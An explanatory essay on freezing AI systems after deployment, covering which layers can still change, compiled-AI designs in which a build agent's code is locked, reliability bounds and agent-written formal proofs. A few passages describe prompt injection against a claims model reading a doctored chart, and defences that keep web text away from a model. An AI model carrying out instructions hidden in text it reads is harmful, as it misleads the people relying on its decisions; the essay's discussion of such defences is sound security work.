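# Freezing an AI system after deployment: what a fixed core gains in verifiability and loses in adaptation

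## What does it mean to freeze a system after deployment?

Freezing an AI system means ending all changes to the part of it that does the essential work, except through a new version that has passed its checks. A program that decides insurance claims is a simple case. Say an insurer has to decide which patients get a GLP-1 drug, a medicine for diabetes and obesity, at its expense. The rules are short: approve a patient with type 2 diabetes; approve a patient whose body mass index is at least 30 and for whom cheaper treatments have already failed; refuse everyone else. An AI agent writes code that applies these rules. Tests run the code on sample patients, the agent corrects what fails, and once everything passes the insurer locks the code and the agent's part is over. The program then treats the ten-thousandth claim exactly as it treated the first. (The rules come from a worked example that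 Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, give for software that a language model writes once and that then runs mostly as ordinary code.)

The locked part is the *core*, which some authors call the static kernel. The insurer might also run an *adaptive component* beside it, a part whose behaviour may change in production without a new release of the core. An example is a list of fraud signals that updates itself every night from recent claims. The *development phase* is the period in which people and AI agents may write, train, test and change the core, and an agent that does this work is a *build agent*. In the *production phase*, the system handles real claims and nobody may alter the core in place. Each version has its own phases, so version 2 can be in development while version 1 is still deciding claims. The coverage rules serve as a small *specification*, a precise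 statement of what the core must and must not do, and *verification* means showing by test or proof that the core meets it.

A core that no longer changes is the same one that people tested, so the test results still apply to it. But it cannot learn from its mistakes or adjust when drugs, patients or laws change, and every improvement has to wait for a new release.

### What there is to freeze

A program made of three rules has few parts that could change, but most AI systems have more. In the example of Trooskens and colleagues, a language model also reads the patient's chart and extracts the diagnosis and body mass index, because doctors write notes in prose. An insurer might also let the model look up policy documents and keep notes on difficult cases. Each addition is another layer that someone can either freeze or allow to change.

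| Layer | In the claims system | What changes if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The coverage rules and the order of the steps | Which claims the system approves, and what it does with the rest |
| Weights | The numbers inside the language model that training sets | How the model reads any chart at all, including charts nobody thought to re-test |
| Prompts | Standing instructions to the model | What the model looks for, how much it writes, how careful the work is |
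| Stored memory | Notes from earlier cases | The same claim can get a different answer next month |
| Retrieved documents | Policy texts that the system looks up | Answers follow the newest text, including its errors |
| Tools | Other programs that the system calls, such as a patient database | What the system can do, and which facts it works from |
| Configuration | Settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers | Speed, cost and quality, without an edit to the code |
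| Software dependencies | Outside libraries, or a model on another company's servers | Potentially anything, on a date that the supplier picks |

An insurer can lock all its own code and still have its system change, if it rents its language model from a supplier who later replaces that model. In *Deploy-time learning*, the software developer zby lists vendor model updates among the ways a deployed system fails, because they can break prompts and output formats that nobody has touched. zby's remedy is to keep running the old tests even when nothing on one's own side has changed.

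The table omits the claim itself and the conversation in which a user types it, because these are inputs. A program can approve one patient and refuse another without changing. A rough test for whether a system has changed is to submit the same claim in January and in June, keep everything else the user supplies the same, and compare the answers. (If the system has some randomness in it, one compares many answers.) For the purpose of freezing, stored memory counts as part of the system because the user doesn't supply it and usually can't see it, though a programmer may well think of it as a database that the system reads, and so as another input. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, a study of what happens to stored notes when the model is replaced, also treats the store as part of the agent's behaviour.

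### Why frozen weights do not make a frozen system

"The weights are frozen" is a common assurance, and for large language models it is usually true. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the normal order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may collect feedback and train a successor, but conversations do not change the running model's weights. However, the assurance covers only one of the table's eight rows.

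Those seven rows matter more than they used to. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), developers in the first wave of language models attributed a system's ability almost entirely to its weights, and improved the system mostly by modifying or replacing the model. As agents took on longer tasks, developers moved some of the work into the software around the model, so freezing the weights now fixes a smaller share of the system's behaviour.

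Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much an agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. Their agent attempted 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank, four times each. After each attempt, it could write a short rule to a memory store that started empty. A comparison agent could search the same roughly 700 policy documents but kept no notes. When the agent (running on Mistral Large) was told only whether it had passed or failed, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as the comparison agent. When the researchers also gave it the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent never solved.

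The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the agent repeated each task after receiving the answer, so the figures probably overstate how much memory would help with tasks that are merely similar. This hardly matters for the question of freezing, because the same weights still produced different behaviour on the same tasks.

A formula from the line of work behind *Memento-Skills* (2026), a system that stores reusable skills outside a frozen model, makes the mechanism plain:

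π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

The left side, π, is the probability that the whole agent takes action a in situation s, given its memory M. On the right, μ is the probability that the agent retrieves the stored case c, and p is the probability that the language model picks action a given the situation and that case. The sum runs over all stored cases. Freezing the weights fixes only p. Every new note changes M, which changes what the agent retrieves and therefore changes π.

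Memory is only one way in. In early 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them in the weights:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium, to cut delays. Users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.
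- On March 26 it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test.
- On April 16 it added a prompt instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the instruction came out on April 20.

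In the table's terms, these are a configuration change, something close to a memory change, and a prompt change. The interface that other developers use to access the company's models directly was unaffected. Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, blamed the "harness", the software around the model. A checker who compared the weights before and after would have found nothing wrong.

There is still a fair argument for treating the weights as special. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in an essay that if a system retrieves a harmful document, somebody can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Changes to a memory store are easier to inspect and undo than changes to weights. The Initiative also says that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next version. That is true of the model itself, but if the other layers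 can change, it is true of the product only when users have the same prompts, memory and tools as the evaluators had.

Layers can also become mismatched when one is replaced and another is kept. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) describes how a new model is often given the notes that the old model wrote, because rebuilding them is expensive and the original records may be gone. The system starts and the database returns results with no error, and testing the new model alone would miss any problem with how it uses the old notes. A claim that a system is frozen should therefore list which layers are frozen, at which versions, and until what date.

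### Never changing, changing by release, changing while running

People use "frozen" for systems that follow quite different rules about change.

*The frozen kernel* (kody-w, 2026) describes a rare case of a core that never changes. The developer fixed the kernel of an AI platform, a single Python file of roughly 1,500 lines, at version 0.6.0 and intends never to update it. Anyone can check a copy against the original with one command, and an add-on written for the kernel today should run on any copy of it later. Freezing the kernel also has serious drawbacks, which kody-w acknowledges: a slow loop in the kernel stays slow, and a security hole in the kernel can't be patched there. The system as a whole still changes, because the kernel loads add-on agents that provide new behaviour. If add-ons can't meet some future need, kody-w plans to start a separate platform with its own frozen kernel.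 The experiment was two months old when the post appeared, which is too soon to know how much harm the lack of patches will do.

"Freezing" here means that the core changes only when a new version is released, which is the ordinary case. When the coverage rules change, the insurer prepares a new version, checks it, and switches over. The core does not change between releases, and the insurer can identify which version decided any past claim.

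A system that changes while running has no such fixed points. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imagined coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, and nobody decided when they would change. Tablan and colleagues' bank agent has fixed weights, but it also changes while running, through its memory.

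Mixing these up leads to bad arguments. The fact that kody-w's kernel can never receive a security fix is a real objection to it, but the same objection doesn't apply to a claims program that gets a new release every quarter. A user who notices that a chatbot has improved since last year may also wrongly conclude that it learns from conversations, when the company has just shipped new versions.

Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor, is a borderline case of a frozen system. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind Cursor retrains the model on the responses of real users. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from user interactions and turns them into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights and runs automatic evaluations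 on the result. If these show no significant regression, the company deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

By the definitions above, this is change by release, because each version passes a check before it reaches users and stays fixed while it serves them. It is also much like a system that changes while running, because the changes come from live use and arrive several times a day. Whether "release" is still a meaningful term at that pace depends on how many problems the evaluations can detect in the time available.

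### Other names for nearly the same line

Several fields distinguish fixed AI from changing AI, each in its own terms. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt during operation. Some experts call these "offline" and "online" learning, but the FAA avoids those terms because readers may take "online" to mean connected to the Internet.

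In medicine the usual terms are "locked" and "adaptive". The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, used both in a 2019 discussion paper. ISO's *Medical devices* guidance on machine learning uses "continuously learning" rather than "adaptive", while the draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, keeps "adaptive".

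The FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A language model with frozen weights can fail the first requirement, because many such models generate text partly at random. Trooskens and colleagues found that direct calls to a language model were only 95% reproducible even with that randomness set to zero.

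A model like Composer, which its maker retrains on user data and re-tests every few hours, could also count as "learned" in an aircraft but "adaptive" in a hospital. In aviation, a designer may retrain a learned system on data from service, and it still counts as learned if each new version goes through safety assurance before use. The FDA glossary uses "adaptive model" for a model with a defined learning process that changes its behaviour, and adds that developers typically validate such changes.

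## How can an AI agent help build the core and then be taken out of it?

A build agent can be removed from the system once everything it worked out has been written as ordinary code. For example, turning an insurer's coverage policy into a program requires reasoning, but the finished program can then be applied to each new patient without repeating it. Trooskens and colleagues use this approach in a design they call compiled AI, after the compilers that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. A language model writes the code during development, and the code has to pass four checks. In production, the code alone decides which step comes next.

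### From a written specification to locked code

A person first writes the specification as a structured text file that lists the inputs, the steps, the rules for each step and the regulations that apply. A program then selects suitable code from tested templates for common kinds of workflow and tested modules for tasks like querying a database or retrying a failed request. It puts this code and the specification into a prompt, and the model writes the missing part, a function of 20 to 50 lines that contains the business rules.

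Here people wrote and tested the database code beforehand so that the model only has to get the rules right. A language model that writes a whole program may query a database table that doesn't exist.

The assembled program then goes through four checks:

1. **Security.** Scanning tools read the code without running it and look for known dangerous patterns, such as a password left in the text, or a place where a stranger's input could turn into a database command.
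2. **Syntax.** Other tools confirm that the code is well formed and that, for instance, a function that needs a number never gets a piece of text.
3. **Execution.** The code runs on sample inputs in an isolated environment, to show that it finishes, handles errors and returns output of the right shape.
4. **Accuracy.** A program compares the outputs with reference answers that people already know to be right.

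If a check fails, the model gets the error message and writes a new version. Code that passes all four becomes the locked core.

The published pseudocode needs one fix before anyone reuses it. After the model rewrites a function, the pseudocode moves on to the next check without repeating the failed check or any earlier ones. Accuracy is the last check, so a function rewritten for giving wrong answers would go into production without any check of the new version. Trooskens and colleagues say that every program must pass all four checks, so their own software presumably repeats them all after a rewrite.

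### When one step still needs a model

For work such as reading a doctor's notes, Trooskens and colleagues have a variant called Code Factory, in which the fixed code calls a language model for one narrow step. People settle the prompt, the format of the answer and the moment of the call during the development phase. In their worked example, the program handles a claim as follows:

1. It sends the patient's chart to the model, which must return exactly four values: whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, the A1C (a blood test for average blood sugar), the body mass index, and whether cheaper treatments have failed. If the call fails, the program tries again, up to three attempts in all.
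2. If the A1C is outside the range 3 to 20, the model has probably misread something, and the program passes the claim to a person.
3. Otherwise, ordinary code applies the coverage rules to the values.
4. The program logs the decision together with the version number of the rules, so that an auditor can later find the line of code responsible.

The A1C serves only as a sign of misreading and plays no part in the decision. The specification for this example requires a different safeguard, a check that the body mass index is between 10 and 100, but the printed code doesn't contain it. The check may be inside the extraction step, which the example leaves out. If the check is missing, the model misreading 31.0 as 3.1 could cause a refusal, with a clear explanation in the log. A mismatch like this between specification and code is easy to overlook, even in an example of a few dozen lines.

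Range checks also miss plausible mistakes. Suppose the notes mention a mother with type 2 diabetes, and the model reports the diagnosis as the patient's own. The format is correct and the A1C looks normal, so the program approves the claim. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checking the format can't catch this kind of error, and recommend monitoring the extracted values in production.

The same step limits prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in text it will read, but doesn't eliminate it. An agent with access to email or payments might carry out those instructions, whereas the model in the claims program can at worst return four wrong values. But three of those values decide the claim, so a doctored chart could still get it approved. Trooskens and colleagues say that their design "effectively" eliminates prompt injection during execution, which is fair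 only for workflows that call no model in production.

Such workflows may be common. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system, Baya, that writes a program for each web task before running it. In 616 of 627 runs, no text from the websites reached a language model while the program was running, so hostile text on those pages could not mislead a model at that stage.

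### What the experiments found

Trooskens and colleagues tested the version that uses no model in production on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where a system has to choose the right function for a request in plain English and fill in its values. The process produced correct code for 384 tasks, or 96%. The finished code typically ran in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for calling a model directly.

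Writing the code cost 9,600 tokens once, and asking the model directly cost 552 tokens every time. The number of uses at which the two cost the same is therefore

n* = 9,600 / (552 − 0) ≈ 17.4

and the compiled version comes out ahead from the 18th use. After 1,000 uses it has consumed about 57 times fewer tokens.

The calculation is right, but it counts tokens rather than money. At the prices the researchers used, a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. The break-even point in dollars could be anywhere from about 7 to about 33 uses, depending on how the 9,600 tokens divide between the two. The calculation also leaves out the hours people spend writing the specification and reference answers, which will be the larger expense for many companies.

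García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, put the break-even point at 31 to 50 uses. Their build agent works from records of an agent doing the task successfully, with no description of the task, and turns them into a chart of steps that a simple program can follow. They compiled workflows for everyday jobs in simulated phone apps, such as moving an alarm, and tested them on new instances of the same requests. The workflows solved every instance, at 98 times lower cost per run than the agent. This is better evidence for reuse than the 400 function-calling tasks, which are separate requests and so don't test how well one compiled program handles a thousand different inputs.

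The invoice experiment was harder. Trooskens and colleagues used 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, with different layouts and many scanning errors. "Key fields" are items such as the invoice number, date and total.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text-matching rules, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Fixed code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
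| One direct call to the model | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |
| AutoGen, a framework for agents | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 seconds |

The fixed rules did worst where reading requires some understanding, getting about 10% of customer names and 9% of amounts right. Adding a model to do the reading closed the gap of almost 60 points. The code around the model improved line items and typical speed, but accuracy on key fields was the same as with a direct call, and one field in five was still wrong. The median time was 2.7 seconds, but the average was over 10 seconds because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries and the slowest took three minutes.

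### How much "100% reliability" promises

According to Trooskens and colleagues, the function-calling programs that compiled successfully run with 100% reliability and always give the same output for the same input. They can still be wrong. A claims program that approved every patient, for example, would be repeatable but incorrect. Repeatability makes a mistake easier to find and fix, but until someone does, every patient in the same situation gets the same wrong answer.

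The reliability figure depends on the reference answers. All 400 programs passed the syntax and execution checks, including the 16 that returned wrong values, and only comparison with the reference answers revealed those errors. The benchmark came with reference answers, but an insurer has to write its own, and a program can be right about every sample patient and still be wrong about a kind of patient that nobody thought to include.

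The security check also lets some bad code through. In a test on 20 samples of code with planted flaws, it caught 15, or 75%. It raised no false alarms on 20 clean samples. The true detection rate is uncertain with so few samples, but a company that relied on the check alone would be taking a real risk. Human review is the obvious supplement, but the generated code's complexity makes it harder to review. The code scored 23.8 on a standard measure that counts the independent paths through a piece of code, compared with 8 for code written by people.

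Five of the nine researchers work for XY.AI Labs, which has an interest in the answer. *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance*, an article the law firm Foley wrote with two of XY.AI's co-founders, recommends deterministic execution to health-care companies. One of them, Lamara de Brouwer, also co-wrote the compiled AI study. The group has released its benchmark, so outsiders can check the numbers, but it says that nobody has yet used it on another system.

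### Legal rules in a constraint solver

An insurer can state its coverage policy in three lines, but legislation is longer, and much of it consists of exceptions to exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) applies the same division of labour to legislation. A language model reads the law and writes rules in a restricted language, citing the clause behind each one. Legal experts write test cases that the rules have to pass. Software then translates the rules into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver applies the formulas to an applicant's facts in under a millisecond.

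One of their examples is an invented statute on spacecraft crews. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (call this A). Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Pilots with 1,000 hours are exempt in any case (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement when

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

is true, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". For a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, A and B are false, but D is true, and that is enough. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this pilot in all three of their attempts, while GPT-5.4 got it right every time.

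Better instructions didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told Opus to consider each exemption separately, its score on the 68 spacecraft cases fell from 61 to 44, because it began to approve people who didn't qualify. (With the original prompt, the same model name scored 67 a month later, which suggests that the hosted model had changed without notice.)

The solver answered all 225 cases correctly in the researchers' own benchmark, which also covers immigration and construction insurance. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmark takes its correct answers from the same encoded rules that the solver was running. Anything below 100% would have meant a bug in the software. The benchmark also doesn't test the half of the design in which a language model writes the rules, because its rules weren't written by one.

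Simpson and colleagues separate finding the right legal text, turning it into rules and executing the rules, and they claim a guarantee only for the execution. If the model misunderstands the statute and the experts' test cases don't reveal the error, the solver will execute the wrong rule exactly as written.

Their results on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks that other researchers wrote, are stronger evidence. Here the pipeline wrote its own rules from the official task descriptions, and the correct answers came from outside, so a badly written rule could lower the score. Over nine tasks and 949 cases, the results were:

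| System | Correct out of 949 | On three chosen tasks (99 cases) | On six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the solver, facts read by Sonnet 4.6 | 900 | 96 | 804 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 | 88 | 791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 | 75 | 796 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 | 89 | 506 |

GPT-5.4 scored low mostly because of the prompt. On one task it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions, and when the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt, its correct answers rose from 83 to 143 out of 154. The two Claude models are the better comparison, and the solver beats them by two to three percentage points overall.

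The lead is widest, at 8 points over Opus and 21 over Sonnet, on the three tasks that the researchers picked because they suited the design. The researchers had also seen all the test cases for those tasks while developing the rules. On the six tasks they drew at random, the lead is small enough to be chance for both Opus (p = 0.053) and Sonnet (p = 0.24). This difference is roughly what one would expect, because the chosen tasks require combining several separate conditions, which the solver does well. Most of the random tasks depend on how to read a single clause, and a language model does the reading in either design because the facts are written in prose.

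The accuracy gain from the solver also depends on the model it works with. On questions about hearsay evidence, it raised Sonnet's score by 13.8 points but the more capable Opus's by only 3.2. If that pattern continues, accuracy will become a weaker reason to use a solver as models improve, and the case for it will rest on consistent decisions that a lawyer can trace. All three authors work for Aethis, which is developing the system. In its current pilot on UK immigration, the system prepares assessments and solicitors make the decisions.

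### Other ways to arrive at the fixed plan

In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba, experts put an existing procedure into code, often starting from an agent's draft. Of 53 such workflows, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of discussion between a person and the agent. In Qiu and colleagues' account, the code always chooses the path and calls the model only at selected points, twice per incident in both of the systems they run in production. Trooskens and colleagues describe this design as keeping a language model in every decision, which overstates how much it differs from their own.

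One of those systems diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. The procedure includes taking a snapshot of the memory, which briefly stops the server, so an engineer should first redirect its users elsewhere. Before the team wrote this condition into the code, a snapshot was taken of a busy server about six times a quarter. It hasn't happened since. The model suggests a cause and a remedy, and an engineer reviews both.

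On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,000 trips with many constraints, 35.56% of the plans from Qiu and colleagues' blueprint met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a multi-agent system that used the same model. To test whether the blueprint did better only because it contained more knowledge about good travel plans, the researchers added all of its rules to the rival systems' prompts and ran 100 of the trips again. ATLAS scored 24.5 and the blueprint 37.2. The researchers describe these scores as the average share of rules that each plan satisfies, but that can't be right, because the blueprint's score on the full benchmark would be about 71 by that measure. The scores look more like the share of plans without any error. Either way, the gap is large. A plausible reason is that a model can fail to follow an instruction not to visit the same restaurant twice, whereas the blueprint's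 code takes visited restaurants off the list before the model chooses.

This protection covers only the rules that somebody has written into the code. The model mostly handled the traveller's own requirements, such as a budget, and the blueprint violated these more often than ATLAS did, 336 times against 265. Almost two-thirds of the blueprint's plans still failed at least one requirement.

Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026), in *Metadata-Driven AI*, take the model out for a different reason, to keep private data away from it. The model sees only a description of the data and writes a program, which then runs where the data is. For a 1.2-megabyte table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife, the description was about 4 kilobytes and gave the column names, the ranges of values and a few examples. When a user asked which species had caused the most expensive damage, the model returned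 a few lines of code that added up the costs by species. The user can keep the program and run it on next year's file without a model.

Before each run, the software checks that the columns the program needs are present, so the program stops if somebody has renamed one. The check doesn't catch a change of units, so if next year's costs are in thousands of dollars, the program still runs and produces a plausible but wrong ranking.

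Pawlak and colleagues also used this approach for bank statements. An administrator shows the model one sample statement from a bank, corrects the resulting program (over two to four rounds if the layout is difficult), and then uses it for all later statements with the same layout. This helps explain why fixed rules did poorly in the invoice experiment, where they had to handle hundreds of layouts at once. Ordinary code may be able to read documents if each layout has its own program, though Pawlak and colleagues haven't published accuracy figures. To check the program's output, other code compares each holding's stated value with its quantity times its price, and a person compares the sum for each account with the total printed on the statement.

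An organisation that can't write down the procedure in advance can let an agent discover it. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure Networking group does this for faults in its cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault, and a human must approve any action that changes something. After at least ten successful runs, of which 90% followed the same sequence of actions, the procedure can become a fixed series of steps that calls a model only to interpret or classify information. It can become pure code after 50 more successes, near-perfect consistency in the model's classifications, a full set of tests without the model, and a human review.

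Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model grew from zero to about 45%. Roughly 30% used a model for some steps, and 25% still relied on the agent throughout. The cost per incident fell by more than 70%, although this is one company's record of its own system, with no comparison group. The agent also remains available as a fallback. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, a piece of fixed code could no longer read it, so the system automatically went back to using a model for that procedure until it had accumulated a new record of clean runs.

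### Which design fits which task

Trooskens and colleagues recommend fixed code alone when every step has structured input and a clear right answer. When the order of the steps is clear but some steps require understanding language, they recommend fixed code with bounded model calls. They would leave an agent in charge only when the workflow has to be discovered while the system runs.

For the insurer, the choice depends largely on what doctors send. If they fill in a form with coded diagnoses and measurements, the claims program needs no model. If they send notes in prose, a model has to extract the facts, but the decision is still made by code. A letter of appeal that raises circumstances not mentioned in the policy fits neither pattern, and should go to an agent or, given what is at stake for the patient, a person. Trooskens and colleagues expect most real workflows to combine a model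 that extracts facts with code that makes decisions. In those workflows, the insurer removes the build agent after development but keeps a language model in the core to read the notes, and has to freeze and check that model too.

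## What can be verified about a core that no longer changes?

Every test result and proof applies to one exact version of a program. Suppose the insurer tests its claims program in January and a programmer edits one line in February. The January results may still be a good guide to the new version, but somebody has to argue that they are, and that argument can be wrong, as it was with the update that made Claude Code forgetful. If the core is frozen, nobody has to make this argument. The evidence stays valid for every later claim the program processes, so it is worth putting much more effort into gathering it.

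### What 3,000 clean trials show

Say the insurer draws 3,000 claims at random from last year's files and runs them through the locked program, and experts agree with every decision. The program may still get some claims wrong. Let p be the share it gets wrong. A random claim goes right with probability 1 − p, so n independent claims in a row go right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, a value of p that makes this probability smaller than 5% is hard to believe. The borderline is where

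(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without an error, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the program gets fewer than about 0.1% of claims wrong. If it handles 100,000 claims a year, it could still make up to about 100 wrong decisions annually. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million error-free trials, each with a correct answer to compare against.

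The trials have to be independent. Running one claim through ordinary code 3,000 times produces the same answer every time, so it counts as a single trial.

The program must also stay the same throughout the trials. If half the trials used version 1 and half used version 2, the bound for version 2 is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. If a trial fails and a programmer fixes the bug, the count for the repaired program strictly starts again from zero. If a system changes after every claim, each version has had at most one trial. One clean trial gives a bound of 95%, which is almost no information. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut 3/n only works for large n.) Successive versions usually resemble each other, so a long clean record is some evidence about the next one. The trials don't show how much, because that depends on what the last update changed.

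Freezing the core satisfies this assumption, but the bound also assumes that future claims resemble the tested ones. For example, the program might always get a certain kind of claim wrong, one that makes up only one in 10,000 claims. The chance that 3,000 random claims include none of these is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the insurer would probably miss the problem. If a new drug then raises their share to one in 20, the unchanged program gets 5% of all claims wrong, which is fifty times the bound.

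Published reliability tests often don't sample real use. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), Shafique, Miller and Heymann had Claude write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. They then fuzz tested these and the human-written versions by running them on large amounts of random input. The agent-written programs were typically as reliable as the others and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs. Fuzz testing is a fair way to compare two programs, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because random input doesn't represent what people type. This kind of fuzz testing also looks for crashes and hangs, not incorrect output, so a search program that returns the wrong lines can pass.

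### Formal proof and the proof checker

A formal proof covers all the inputs at once. Let d mean that the patient has type 2 diabetes, b the body mass index, and f that cheaper treatments have failed. The specification is that for every d, b and f,

approve(d, b, f) = d ∨ (b ≥ 30 ∧ f)

Suppose the program works in three steps. If d is true, it approves. Otherwise, if b is below 30, it refuses. Otherwise, it approves if f is true and refuses if not. The proof goes through the cases:

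- If d is true, the program approves, and the formula is true because its left side is.
- If d is false and b is below 30, the program refuses, and both sides of the "or" are false.
- If d is false and b is at least 30, the program's answer is f, and the formula also reduces to f.

These cases cover every patient, although b can take infinitely many values. The proof doesn't depend on how common each case is, so it would still hold after the change in claims that invalidated the statistical bound. However, it applies only to the current program. If a programmer replaces "below 30" with "30 or below", the proof fails for a patient at exactly 30.

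Three cases are easy to follow, but a proof about real software can have millions of steps, and a person would miss a bad one. Engineers therefore have the proof written in a formal language and give it to a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. This checking is mechanical, even though finding a proof can take great ingenuity. Well-known proof checkers include Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle.

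This difference makes writing proofs a good task for a build agent. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it hardly matters if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent must try again. The checker is also small, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than everything an agent writes.

### What build agents have proved

The usual comparison is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart) that people verified by hand. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few companies could justify that much work for ordinary software, particularly software they expected to change.

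In 2026 the human effort needed to verify software fell sharply. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language that tools can analyse. The tool GNATprove turns each program into *proof obligations*, small statements such as "this number never exceeds the length of the list", and passes them to automatic solvers. If a solver can't prove one, the agent gets an error message, often with a counterexample, and revises the code or the proof. Philipp chose the direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

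GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations over about 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of them belong to one data structure that a person wrote. The proofs vary widely in how much they establish. For the hash functions, AES encryption and one method of key exchange, they show that the code computes the right mathematical function. For all the newer encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers, and for all the communication protocols, they mainly show the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside the program's memory, which doesn't rule out encrypting a message with the wrong key.

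Philipp estimates that using the agent cut developer time by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version, while supervising the agent took about six hours, a factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on writing the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. The comparison covers only one scheme and one developer, and Philipp calls it illustrative. Still, producing three such pieces of software with 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees would have been remarkable a few years earlier.

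Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report a harder project in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, in which they used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. The proof is 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about a fifth of it, and agents wrote the rest. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions plus rented computers. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, many as short as a request to finish one proof.

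Their theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, with interrupts at any moment, and after power failures. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One was in its search program, grep, which silently stopped searching when it reached a line of 1,023 characters or more. A fuzz test that looks for crashes would have missed this bug.

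The xv6 theorem is also a literal example of evidence that applies to only one version. It describes the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, which appear in the proof as data, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. But any edit to the source code produces different bytes, and the old theorem doesn't cover the new kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. The median update took an agent 35 minutes, which would make frequent checked releases much more practical. The longest took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the source code had changed the specification as well as the addresses in memory.

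The third project covers far more software and proves less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to some part of a library. These tests check whether the code crashes on the inputs tried, and Claude proved that it can't crash on any input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such test programs and apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and a single-threaded program running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The work took a few weeks.

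A proof can cover far more inputs than testing can. A 20-byte file can take 256²⁰ forms, about 10⁴⁸, so no amount of random testing could cover even very short files.

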